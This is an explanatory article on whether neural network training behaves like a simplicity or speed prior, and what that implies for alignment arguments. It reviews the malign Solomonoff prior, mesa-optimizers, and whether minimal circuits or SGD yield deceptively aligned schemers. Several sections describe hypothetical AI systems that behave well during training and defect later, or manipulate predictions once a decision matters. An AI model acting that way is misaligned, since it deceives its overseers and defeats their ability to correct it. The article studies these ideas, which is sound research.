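# Treating neural network training as a simplicity prior in alignment arguments

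## The idea that training picks the simplest program that fits

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act on the aims their developers intend. Much of its theory concerns systems more capable than any in use, so researchers have to predict what a trained neural network will be like without training it. One common way is to treat training as a search through computer programs and assume that it ends at the shortest program that fits the training data, or at the one that best balances shortness and speed. Researchers have used this assumption to argue about whether a model will answer questions honestly and which goals it will acquire.

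A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights stay fixed while the network runs, but its activations, the intermediate values it computes, change with every input. Developers summarize the network's errors on the training examples in a single number, the training loss, and lower it by gradient descent. They calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, move every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeat, often millions of times.

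### Many functions fit the same data

A low training loss determines how a network behaves on the training examples, but not on other inputs. *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) illustrates this with an invented category, the "thneeb". Every thneeb in the training set is red and has the same shape. Given a choice between a new object of that shape in another colour and a red object of a different shape, most people would call the first a thneeb, but a neural network would probably pick the second.

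Hubinger (2022), in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, used a version with two classes. Suppose the training set contains blue triangles, labelled class 1, and red squares, labelled class 2, and the experimenter swaps the colours at test time. Two colours and two shapes make four combinations, and the training data covers only two of them. Four functions therefore fit the data perfectly. One classifies by colour and another by shape. The third assigns class 1 to anything that is blue or triangular, and the fourth only to things that are both. Adding a million more blue triangles and red squares would not distinguish the four functions, because they all give the same answers on those images.

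Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning process arrive at one solution rather than another when both fit the training data equally well. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines it similarly, as the factors other than the data that influence which solution a network finds. Every learning method needs an inductive bias. The philosopher Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that the assumptions that let a method succeed in some circumstances make it fail in others.

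Hubinger told the audience that networks in this situation always end up with the colour detector. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues had run a similar experiment in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021). They built training sets of simple coloured shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, then tested the networks on images where the cues disagreed. A plain feedforward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all classified almost entirely by colour, consistently across ten random starting points. The researchers also measured how small a convolutional network could be and still learn each cue to within 1% training error. Colour took about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 weights were not enough for orientation. That ranking closely matches the order in which the networks relied on the cues, as one would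 expect if training favours simple solutions.

The word "always" is too strong, though. On photographs of faces, the same team found a weaker preference, for ethnicity over gender and age, and none of the three cues fully accounted for the networks' accuracy. Related work tests networks on photographs that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) reviews this work and reports that the measured preference shifts with the training data, how experimenters alter the images during training, and the design of the test. A network that classifies by texture may still encode shape in its activations. The colour result is good evidence that a strong inductive bias exists, but weaker evidence about what that bias will favour on another task.

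### Description length and the Solomonoff prior

To calculate with "simple", alignment researchers borrow from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of programs. The description length of a program or model is the number of bits needed to write it down in a stated language. Kolmogorov complexity, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string or function on a chosen universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program:

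K_U(x) = the smallest length of any program p for which machine U, running p, outputs x.

A string of a million zeros has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

Bayesian statistics supplies the other half of the picture. A prior is a probability assigned to each hypothesis before seeing the data; the posterior is the probability after the data has ruled out some hypotheses and made others less likely. The Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, comes from feeding a universal machine with fair coin flips in place of a program. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x. Any particular program of n bits turns up with probability 2^(-n), so

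M(x) = the sum of 2^(-length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The shortest program contributes the largest term, and the total is roughly 2^(-K), where K is that program's length. Any distribution with weights of about that size is a simplicity prior. Under it, a hypothesis ten bits longer than a rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. If both fit the data perfectly, that ratio doesn't change, which is precisely what it means for such a learner to settle on the simplest program that fits.

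When hypotheses fit the data imperfectly, length and fit trade off. In logarithmic terms, the hypothesis with the highest posterior minimizes the sum of its own description length and the number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of feature learning on this sum. Suppose a rule based on shape takes 100 more bits to describe than a rule based on colour, but saves a tenth of a bit on each example because colour is occasionally misleading. Beyond 1,000 examples, the shape rule gives the shorter total description. Marty and colleagues predict that networks will move from simple shortcuts to complex features at such crossover points, and on a partly synthetic benchmark they found that networks followed the same sequence of solutions as an optimal compressor. In Hubinger's example,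 colour is never misleading during training, so there is no crossover point.

An idealized inductor is a perfect Bayesian learner with a simplicity or speed prior, used as a stand-in for real training. It is attractive because it comes with a strong guarantee. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that a Bayesian mixture's total prediction loss, in bits, exceeds that of any hypothesis in the mixture by at most the negative base-2 logarithm of that hypothesis's prior weight. If the best available rule has a weight of 2^(-300), the learner's total loss is at most 300 bits more than that rule's, however long the data runs. But no computer can carry out Solomonoff's version of this learner exactly.

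K also depends on the machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other by first reading an interpreter, so switching machines changes K by at most the interpreter's length, which does not depend on the string. Textbooks call this the invariance theorem. People often take it to mean that the choice of machine hardly matters, which is fair for very long strings because the interpreter's length becomes negligible per bit. Sterkenburg objects that for any one string, two machines can be chosen to make the difference between its two complexities as large as one likes.

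The objection matters for alignment arguments because they usually compare two hypotheses that fit the same data, such as two goals a model might have. If an interpreter that lets one machine run the other's programs takes up to 500 bits in either direction, the difference in length between the shortest programs for the two goals can shift by up to 1,000 bits from one machine to the other. A claim that one goal is 50 bits simpler than the other then means little until someone specifies the machine.

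### Speed priors

K does not account for running time, and a short program can take extremely long to run. Schmidhuber (2000), in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, introduced the speed prior to correct for this. It starts from the postulate that everything that cannot be computed within time t, even by the most efficient method of computing everything, should have a total probability proportional to 1/t. In phase i, that method runs every program of length l, up to i bits, for 2^(i-l) steps, so each extra bit halves a program's running time. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, and the speed prior gives it half the weight.

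The construction draws on a measure due to Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of run time to length:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p + log2 of p's run time) over all programs p that output x.

Under Levin's measure, doubling the run time counts as much as adding one bit to the program. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that Schmidhuber's prior instead gives a program of length l and run time t a weight of 2^(-2l)/t, up to a constant factor, so one extra bit of length lowers the weight as much as a fourfold increase in run time. They proposed a variant with weight 2^(-l)/t, which matches Levin's measure.

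The difference can reverse which of two programs is preferred. For example, one program might be 100 bits long and run for 2^40 steps (about a trillion), while another with the same output is 120 bits long and runs for 2^10 steps (about a thousand).

| Prior | Weight of a program | 100 bits, 2^40 steps | 120 bits, 2^10 steps | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | 2^(-l) | 2^(-100) | 2^(-120) | the short program |
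| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2^(-2l)/t | 2^(-240) | 2^(-250) | the short program |
| Variant by Filan and colleagues | 2^(-l)/t | 2^(-140) | 2^(-130) | the fast program |

Alignment researchers mostly use "speed prior" more loosely, for any prior that penalizes the computation a program uses when it runs, either in addition to its length or instead of it. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* lists several possible measures of computation: the average or maximum number of steps a Turing machine takes, the number of gates in a circuit, and the circuit's depth, which is the longest chain of gates from input to output. These measures need not agree with one another or with the formal priors. Step counts alone do not define a probability distribution, because infinitely many Turing machines finish within any given number of steps, so the prior must also penalize length in some way.

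*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a 2022 post, accordingly combines a penalty on program length in bits with a penalty on running time in steps, and treats their relative weight as something to measure. It also points out that ordinary networks run for a fixed number of layers. One pass therefore takes the same time whichever function the weights encode, so the architecture caps computation rather than penalizing each additional step.

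### Why a uniform draw favours simple functions

Developers do not normally add a term for program length to the training loss, so any simplicity prior in a network needs another explanation. The best-known one is a counting argument about padding, and *From SLT to AIT*, a post from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, gives a clear version of it.

Suppose a machine's programs are all exactly 20 bits long, and we draw one at random, with all 1,048,576 equally likely. If the machine needs only 8 bits to specify a certain function and ignores the rest, the other 12 bits can take any value, so 2^12 = 4,096 programs compute that function. A function that needs 15 bits leaves 5 free, so 2^5 = 32 programs compute it. We are therefore 4,096/32 = 128 times as likely to draw a program for the first function as for the second. This ratio is 2^7, where 7 is the difference in length, 15 minus 8.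 With 30-bit programs, both counts would be 1,024 times larger and the ratio would still be 128. In this set-up, a uniform distribution over programs gives a simplicity prior over functions, without any built-in preference for simplicity, because more programs compute the simpler functions.

The ratio compares only two functions. If 128 different 15-bit functions also fit the data, they have 4,096 copies in total, so a random draw from the programs that fit is as likely to give one of them as to give the 8-bit function. The simplest program can therefore be the most probable single result and still have less than an even chance of being drawn.

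For neural networks, the weights play the role of the fixed-length program. A network's architecture defines a parameter-function map, the many-to-one map from weights to the input-output function they compute. If many of the weights can change a lot without changing the function, those weights act like the free bits. The number of copies corresponds to the function's volume, its share of weight space under the distribution from which developers draw the initial weights. In an error bound that Goodfire derives for Bayesian learning on networks, the negative logarithm of a volume replaces K. If the weights that compute a function to within some chosen tolerance fill 1/1,024 of the space, the function counts as ten bits long.

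The post leaves open whether ten bits in this sense resemble ten bits of program. Its author expects that a universal machine can imitate a network with little overhead, so anything simple for the network is also fairly simple for the machine. The converse is probably false in general. A family of polynomials also has a parameter-function map, but there is little reason to think that volume in that family tracks program length. Transformers that write out intermediate reasoning can in principle imitate a general computer, but a proof for them turned out to be harder than the author had hoped.

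### The idealization as three claims

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* states the working assumption that large networks basically implement short programs, that training searches the space of programs until it finds one that does well, and that the inductive bias breaks ties. Any of these three claims could be true while the others are false.

1. The network's prior over functions tracks description length.
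2. Gradient descent behaves like conditioning that prior on the training data.
3. The data and compute are large enough for the idealized posterior to describe the result of an actual training run.

The padding argument bears only on the first. Even there, Sterkenburg raises a difficulty that experiments alone cannot remove. Every predictor corresponds to some description-length function, just as every probability distribution corresponds to some code, so the claim that networks favour short descriptions is nearly empty. It gains content when someone specifies the description language in advance, and an alignment argument must then show that its conclusion holds in that language. There are several rival candidates for the measure of simplicity.

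The third claim concerns scale. An idealized inductor weighs every program at once, whereas a training run has one network, a limited set of examples and a limited compute budget, so it may fail to find even a very simple function. An argument about which program wins in the limit does not establish how far a real training run is from that limit.

The second claim fails if training has high path dependence, meaning that the final model depends heavily on the route training took and not only on the data and the prior. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a 2022 post, explains that researchers can reason in terms of priors and updates and skip the details of training when path dependence is low. When it is high, they have to work out which features the network learns first, because learning one feature early can remove the pressure to learn another later. Measuring the finished candidates,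 whether for simplicity or anything else, would then not be enough to predict which one training will produce.

In the colour example, Hubinger's account is that the network learns a colour detector because it is simpler and easier for gradient descent to implement than a shape detector. Cotra adds a different explanation. Once the network recognizes red perfectly, the loss is already as low as it can go, so nothing drives further search for a shape detector. Both accounts predict a colour detector in an ordinary run. They predict different results if a developer first trains the network on grey images, so that it learns shape, and then switches to the coloured ones. If gradient descent conditions a prior on the coloured data, the earlier training on shape should not affect the final result, but if the order of learning matters, the shape detector may well stay.

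Scimeca and colleagues ran a comparable experiment. They took networks that already classified by shape, displaced the weights by varying amounts, and trained them again on data that left the choice of cue open. The networks kept using shape after small displacements but shifted to colour after large ones. The same data thus produced different functions depending on where training began, even though random starting points had consistently led to colour. A defender of the idealization can answer that developers start from random weights, which are almost never close to those of a shape detector. That answer covers a single run from scratch on a fixed data set, but it is much weaker for a model trained in several stages on different data, where each stage starts from the weights the last one produced. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both high and low path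 dependence plausible, with a continuum between them.

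## How the picture entered alignment writing

Early proponents of the idealized inductor meant it as a theory of prediction, not a description of neural networks. Alignment researchers first used it as a stand-in for very capable systems, and only later as a description of what gradient descent produces.

### From prediction to ideal agents

Solomonoff induction, which is prediction with the Solomonoff prior, only forecasts the next symbol. Marcus Hutter extended it in 2000 to an agent called AIXI, which also acts and receives rewards. At each step, AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations, weights each by its length, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. The guarantee on total loss for prediction does not carry over to action, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If AIXI's prior gives enough weight to a program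 in which every unfamiliar action leads to disaster, it may never try such an action and so never learn that the program is wrong. No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter also defined a version that limits program length and computing time.

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger explained why alignment researchers would start from perfect learners. Experiments on current models can miss problems that appear only in far more capable systems. Assuming perfect capabilities lets researchers study those problems, but they will miss any that appear only when capabilities are weak.

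### The malign-prior argument

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016) that Solomonoff induction would be dangerous even if someone could run it. ("Universal prior" is another name for the Solomonoff prior.) If people used Solomonoff induction for an important decision, much of the prediction might come from programs that contain intelligent beings with their own goals. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) added rough estimates and replies to objections.

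The argument's first premise is that short programs can contain reasoners. A program can produce a string by simulating a whole universe and reading bits from one place in it. Xu's example was Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. In the most favourable programming language, the rule takes about 6 bytes. Xu allowed 8 more for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a procedure that reads one cell at regular intervals, for a total of 16 bytes. The 8 bytes are a guess. Patterns of only 10 cells can grow forever, but endless growth is much simpler than intelligent life, and Xu gave a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for the whole program. Even 1,000 bytes is small compared with the megabyte or more of information that Xu estimated the inductor would have seen before making an important decision.

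The second premise is that the reasoners have a motive to influence whoever uses the prior. Beings who worked out the laws of their universe might notice that a short program generates it. They could then infer that their own behaviour contributes to the predictions of anyone who uses the prior. They could steer decisions in other universes by controlling the places a simple program would read from. Even if only one in a thousand such civilizations tries this, specifying one that does adds only about 10 bits.

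Finally, the reasoners' predictions have to outweigh those of their main competitor, the direct program, which simulates our universe and reads off the right sensor. Singling out one unremarkable camera in a universe takes many bits. The reasoners can save some of them by considering only cases where someone is making an important decision with a version of the prior that favours their universe. Xu guessed that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. These guesses imply a saving of 30 to 40 bits, which multiplies the reasoners' weight by between a billion and a trillion. They would then predict accurately until a prediction mattered, and falsify that one.

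Xu argued that a program that predicts well and later switches need not be longer than one that simply predicts well. The beings decide to switch by reasoning, so the switch does not have to be written into the program and adds no bits.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that the inductor's guarantee limits the damage. With enough data, no computable method predicts better than Solomonoff induction, so programs that keep predicting badly lose their influence. But the guarantee limits only total loss, so it still allows a few well-timed errors. If the direct program has a prior weight of 2^(-300), the guarantee allows 300 bits of loss. Giving the true outcome a probability of 1/1,024 adds 10 bits, so the inductor could make 30 such errors, and one might be enough to do the damage.

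*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* objects instead that the beings could not know how events in their universe become output. For every program that writes a 1 when some event happens, an equally long one writes a 0, so any attempt at control would be guesswork. Christiano replied that this ambiguity is just as much of a problem for the direct program, since the people who build a camera don't know about the output channel either. A civilization trying to be read could also use many channels at once. The two sides never settled how many bits each program needs, and the conclusion depends on the difference in length.

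### Which premises need unlimited computation

A short program contains reasoners only if it runs long enough for life to evolve. The reasoners beat the direct program only if they can also study other universes in enough detail to work out who uses the prior and what they use it for. The Solomonoff prior does not penalize any of this computation, however long it takes.

The motive raises a different problem, because it requires someone to be using the prior. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out that the prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a program can neither use it nor simulate anyone who does. Christiano had already given a partial answer in the discussion of the earlier response. He wrote that nobody runs all the programs, and that the argument concerns systems that reason abstractly about what the prior would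 predict. In that case nobody simulates the beings in full, and they have a motive only if their choices are correlated closely enough with what someone else concludes about them. Christiano expected many people to reject the argument at that step.

A speed prior penalizes computation, and Xu thought it might reduce the reasoners' share. Under a prior with weight 2^(-length)/time, the reasoners' program would lose 40 bits if it ran 2^40 times as long as the direct program, which would cancel the whole advantage Xu estimated. However, the direct program may also have to simulate a universe, so the reasoners' program might not take that much longer.

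Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, argued in a review of Xu's post that the problem does not depend on Solomonoff induction. It needs a learner that prefers simple explanations, looks for hypotheses specifically about its own observations, and can reason well enough to consider which simple universes would contain simulations of it. Such a learner might conclude that it is in a simulation and act to please the simulators. No program has to run for aeons, since the learner only has to think about such universes. Kosoy concluded that speed priors and neural networks could have the same weakness. This makes the argument relevant to physical systems, but the premise is now about what a capable model would come to believe, rather than which programs the prior contains.

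The argument remains unsettled. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth came to take it more seriously. Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts, and Wyeth thought this might leave it open to manipulation. Wyeth still had many reservations about whether such an attack would work.

### Learned search

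The concern then moved from simulated universes to trained networks. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered networks that themselves run an optimization algorithm, searching through possible plans or answers for those that score well on some objective. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer and the training process that produces it the base optimizer. The mesa-optimizer's objective can differ from the base optimizer's, and they called the problem of making the two match inner alignment.

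"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses the simplicity prior to explain why training would produce search. Some tasks need very complex behaviour, and base optimizers tend to favour algorithms of low complexity, so training should favour compressed ways of generating that behaviour, such as search. For example, a procedure that finds a route through any maze is much shorter than a list of routes through a million mazes. A network also needs less information in its weights if it works out the important features of its surroundings while it runs.

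Hubinger and colleagues expected penalties on computation to have the opposite effect, discouraging search because it repeats the same steps many times. But they also warned that if a network learns to search anyway, a penalty on running time could favour an objective that is quick to evaluate over the one the developers intended.

The paper adopted the preference for short programs, though not the exact Solomonoff prior, and added a claim about what short programs contain. Whether that claim holds depends on the description language. A programming language has loops, so a hundred rounds of search need hardly more code than one. In a plain feedforward network, each layer has its own weights, so each extra round of search needs more weights. Human evolution, the usual example of an optimizer that produced another optimizer, had to encode everything in a small genome. Large networks often have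 many more weights than they need to fit their data, so they may be under less pressure to compress.

In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of the paper, the team said it had deliberately offered theoretical considerations instead of concrete examples. *My naive take on risks from learned optimization* asks what experiment could disprove the claim about compressed policies.

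### Whether the smallest circuit can be deceptive

If the trouble in Solomonoff induction comes from placing no limit on computation, penalizing computation might remove it. Christiano's *Open question* (2018) asks whether the smallest Boolean circuit for a task could contain a daemon, Christiano's term for a reasoner that performs the task only because doing so serves its own goals. Boolean circuits are networks of logic gates without loops. Every step of computation needs its own gate, so the smallest circuit for a task is also the one that computes least.

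Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task would not contain a daemon. A daemon has to work out whether it should predict well, and a smaller circuit could solve the task equally well by skipping that reasoning and assuming the answer is yes. This is hard to prove, because the daemon's reasoning could be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could find the part to remove. Christiano thought the question mattered little in itself, since almost all realistic learning methods involve a strong simplicity prior, but that it was useful as a tractable version of harder problems.

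In a 2019 post, Hubinger answers that the smallest circuit can be deceptive. The post begins with the case against a pure simplicity bias. Many short programs combine a simple objective with a powerful search, and for a complex enough task the simplest solution is probably one of them. Most simple objectives are not the intended one, yet a program with almost any objective may behave well in training if being selected helps it later. A program that behaves well in training as a means to its own goal is called a schemer or, in much of this literature, deceptively aligned. A schemer spends time checking whether training is over, so one might expect a penalty on time to remove it.

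Hubinger's counterexample uses tasks that require learning, such as classifying an image according to a set of labelled examples supplied with it.

1. Suppose that for some set of such tasks, the fastest solution is to search for a model that fits the examples and then run that model.
2. Suppose that on at least one task in the set, the search finds a deceptive model.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task that begins in a randomly chosen member of the set.
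4. The smallest circuit that does well on the combined task is the same search procedure, so on some inputs it runs a deceptive model.

The penalty on computation applies to the whole circuit, including any search it runs for a model, and the fastest search does not generally find the fastest model. If the search looks for simple models, a circuit selected only for size still contains a bias toward simplicity.

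Readers' objections centred on the first assumption. One asked why the smallest circuit would search instead of having the right answers built in. Hubinger replied that a table of answers grows with every new task, whereas a learning algorithm needs a roughly constant amount of computation per task and eventually requires less than the table. The reader conceded the point about tables but still expected the fastest solution to be a collection of good shortcuts for specific problems. Another reader noticed that the proof never uses any property of deception, or even the fact that the circuit searches. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, then there is a single task whose smallest circuit misbehaves. The evidence for deception must therefore come entirely from the two assumptions.

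A later comment on *Open question*, apparently by Christiano, calls the counterexample reasonably convincing but not a reason to abandon penalties on computation. It suggests that if a safe search method existed and worked as well as the alternatives, people judging a model's predictions could also favour models that used it internally, but it leaves open whether this would work. In any case, gradient descent trains a network of fixed size rather than searching for the smallest circuit. Hubinger added a footnote saying that the argument about the simplest program does not apply straightforwardly to real machine learning.

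### From the simplest program to a random network

Xu's other 2020 post, *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, explicitly makes the step to real training. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small sample of the data.) Xu first argued that a random model that pursues the training objective would probably be a schemer. Xu took this as the default expectation for SGD too, so anyone who disagrees has to show that SGD systematically favours other models. Xu also argued that SGD favours schemers even more, because a network would probably understand its training before its goals had become aligned. This second argument is about the order in which a network learns things, so it assumes some path dependence and needs no simplicity prior.

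A 2021 debate linked neural networks more closely to priors. It followed a proposed formal solution to inner alignment, which assumed a Bayesian learner that gives some prior weight to the true hypothesis. Kosoy suggested approximating such a learner by training a network on artificial environments drawn from a bounded simplicity prior. This prior could be the usual weighting of programs by length, with a cap on computing resources, or a network with random weights. Kosoy called the second option more speculative, but reasoned that since trained networks favour simple functions, an untrained one probably does too.

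Hubinger doubted that such training would produce a capable model, because successful architectures suit patterns common in the real world rather than simplicity in general. Kosoy replied that any such pattern could be built into the prior, and that a random network might already have exactly the biases of its architecture. The proposal replaced an uncomputable distribution with one that anybody can sample from. Neither Hubinger nor Kosoy offered measurements of what a random network computes.

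Hubinger's side of the exchange still used Kolmogorov complexity. In a toy model, an aligned agent and a schemer share the same search procedure and differ only in their objectives, U, so

K(aligned agent) - K(schemer) ≈ K(U_aligned) - K(U_schemer).

Hubinger expected the aligned objective to be much more complex, and thought SGD was more like picking the single most probable hypothesis than averaging over all of them. Kosoy objected that the proposal would draw training and deployment from the same prior, so a model could not tell when to defect. Hubinger thought no competitive system could meet that condition.

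### How much the later arguments inherited

Researchers soon applied these ideas to more specific questions. In 2021 they considered whether a model would report what it knows, and in a 2022 talk Hubinger considered which goals training selects. In a 2023 report on schemers, Carlsmith took Hubinger's notion of simplicity to mean the length of the code needed to write an algorithm down. Carlsmith also found that discussions of the subject were often vague about what simplicity means and in what sense SGD selects for it.

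During a 2024 dispute over counting arguments, critics objected that the intuitions in the literature on scheming came from Solomonoff induction, a model that no physical system can realize. The history partly supports them, since Christiano's question about circuits grew out of the malign-prior argument, and Hubinger answered it by reasoning from the simplest program to a schemer. Replying that real systems approximate Solomonoff induction doesn't help much. A commenter on Wyeth's post, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, notes that any real robot would have to use an approximation, to which the argument may or may not apply. Defenders also answer the worry about the choice of machine by noting that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulates, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that computable approximations do not always converge.

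An argument's origin does not make it wrong, and Hubinger denied that Solomonoff induction was the reason for expecting deceptive alignment. Hubinger reported using the formalism in the 2024 dispute only to show that the critics' own reasoning was mathematically unsound. Hubinger was willing in principle to count over a network's actual weights, but thought nobody understood the space of weights well enough to do it effectively.

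In a separate exchange, Hubinger said that essentially all hope for neural networks' inductive biases came from their being unlike an actual simplicity prior. The other participant thought a simplicity prior would be good news for alignment, but would have been shocked if networks' preference for simple functions had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. Although they disagreed about whether such a prior was dangerous, neither was relying on real networks to match it.

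## What "simple" can mean for a neural network

In an alignment argument, the claim that one model is simpler than another could be about the model's algorithm, its weights, its behaviour or the computation it performs. A model can be simple in one of these respects and complex in another, so an argument that is sound for one measure of simplicity may fail for a different one.

### The candidates

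Hubinger's notion of simplicity is code length, the measure closest to Kolmogorov complexity. Carlsmith calls it "re-writing simplicity" because it involves rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. It is hard to apply because researchers rarely know a network's full algorithm and no general procedure finds the shortest program.

Carlsmith prefers to measure an algorithm's simplicity by the number of weights the network uses to encode it. This measure doesn't require translating the algorithm into another language. Training could plausibly favour algorithms that use fewer weights, because they leave more weights free for other work that lowers the loss. Carlsmith leaves open how to count the weights, for example when a single weight serves several purposes or matters only slightly.

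Weight norm avoids that problem by measuring the total size of the weights, for example the sum of their squares. Developers often reduce it directly through weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step. However, if only the sign of the output matters, halving all the weights in the last layer lowers the norm without changing any answer. Comparing norms therefore requires fixing either the precision of the weights or how far from zero the output must be.

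Volume depends on the architecture, on the distribution of initial weights, and on how closely a network must match a function to count as computing it. (The learning coefficient, from singular learning theory, describes how volume shrinks as that tolerance goes to zero.)

A function is smooth if small changes in the input make only small changes in the output. Mathematicians often describe this as low frequency, meaning that the function is made up mostly of slowly varying waves. Smoothness depends only on how outputs relate to inputs, so two networks that give the same output for every input are equally smooth, even if they use different algorithms.

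The last group consists of the measures of computation that speed priors penalize, such as circuit depth, number of gates and running time.

### When "simpler" only means "more probable"

Some writers also call a hypothesis simpler just because it has a higher prior probability, which Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity. This usage doesn't measure any property of the model. In Carlsmith's example, a thousand people in a town are all equally likely to be the murderer. "The murderer is a man" starts at about 50%, so one bit of evidence is enough to establish it. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" needs more evidence only because fewer suspects fit that description.

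Trivial simplicity makes a simplicity argument circular. Suppose someone argues that training favours simpler models, that schemers are simpler than aligned models, and that training therefore favours schemers. If "simpler" means "more likely to come out of training", the first claim is true by definition and the second restates the conclusion. Defining "simpler" as "shorter when rewritten as code" avoids this, but then both claims could be false and both need evidence. An argument can also go wrong if its author defends one claim using the first definition and the other using the second.

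Occam's razor avoids this circularity because it connects probability to an independent measure of simplicity. Volume is a borderline case, because a function's volume is defined as its probability under random initialization. Random networks therefore favour functions with large volume by definition. The substantive questions are whether gradient descent also favours these functions and whether they are simple by some other measure. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), for example, compares a function's probability under random weights with how unevenly its outputs are split between 0 and 1.

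### Three functions in different orders

Comparing three functions shows how much the measures can differ. Each function takes a black-and-white image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, which is a million bits, and outputs 0 or 1.

- The hash function returns the first bit of SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random. It splits the image into 1,954 blocks and puts each through 64 rounds, for a total of about 125,000 rounds, each of which needs the result of the one before.
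- The linear classifier multiplies every pixel by its own random 16-bit coefficient, adds up the results and answers 1 if the sum is positive.
- The lookup table answers 1 for a million stored random images and 0 for everything else.

The figures below are rough estimates for straightforward ways of building each function.

| Measure | Hash | Linear classifier | Lookup table | Order, simplest first |
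|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code length | 10,000 bits | 16 million bits | 1 trillion bits | hash, linear, table |
| Weights, if each layer has its own | hundreds of millions | 1 million | 1 trillion | linear, hash, table |
| Weights, if the network can reuse layers in a loop | tens of thousands | 1 million | 1 trillion | hash, linear, table |
| Layers that must run in sequence | over 100,000 | 1 | 2 | linear, table, hash |
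| Chance that flipping a random pixel changes the answer | 1 in 2 | under 1 in 1,000 | almost 0 | table, linear, hash |

If the weights are of similar size, weight norm ranks the functions in the same order as the number of weights does. Nobody has calculated volumes for functions like these, but their order by volume clearly depends on how much error is allowed. If a network only has to be right on 99% of random images, the lookup table is indistinguishable from a function that always answers 0. Many settings of the weights produce that constant function, so the table would probably have the largest volume. If the network must also get every stored image right, the table probably has the smallest volume.

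Other measures also give different results depending on how they are applied. The table is smooth on average, but flipping any pixel of a stored image changes the answer, so a worst-case measure would count it as very rough. The table is also fast to run, since an ordinary computer can find an image in a sorted list of a million with about 20 comparisons. As a circuit, it is shallow but very large, because it needs gates for every stored image.

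The hash shows most clearly that a short program can require a lot of computation. Its 125,000 rounds, like the rounds of a learned search, add hardly any code, but a network without loops needs separate weights for each one. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, expects the smallest circuit that fits the data to share much of the statistical power of the shortest program, except on tasks where the program's running time greatly exceeds its length.

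### What theorems establish about the links

Different measures could still coincide for the functions that networks learn, and several recent theorems connect pairs of them. Jacot relates circuit size to a weight norm for residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. The norm counts each weight according to how much it affects the network's output. If the norm is small, most of the connections can be removed without changing the output much, so a small circuit can imitate the network. In the other direction, Jacot builds a residual network from a series of circuits.

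Using the two constructions to translate a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates in the worst case. If the best circuit for a task has 10,000 gates, the network with the smallest norm is only guaranteed to correspond to a circuit of up to 100 million gates, ignoring constant factors. The norm also mixes circuit size with smoothness, two properties that Jacot describes as essentially "orthogonal" in high dimensions. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold needs only a tiny circuit but is not smooth, while a typical smooth function of many inputs needs a huge circuit.

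Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, note that it is not yet clear whether practical optimizers minimize Jacot's norm. They also describe a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that, in a wide feedforward network, functions that a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionately large part of weight space. Small feedforward networks can encode small circuits, so this gives some support to the idea that volume in weight space tracks circuit size. Whether it extends to all short programs is an open question.

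#### Weight norm and Kolmogorov complexity

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a direct link to K. Let δ be the gap between neighbouring values that a weight can take, and let ‖θ‖ₚᵖ be the sum of the absolute values of the weights, each raised to the power p. Then for any computable function f,

the smallest ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ of any network that computes f ~ K(f) / log2 K(f),

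where "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. With p = 1, the left side is the total size of the weights in units of δ.

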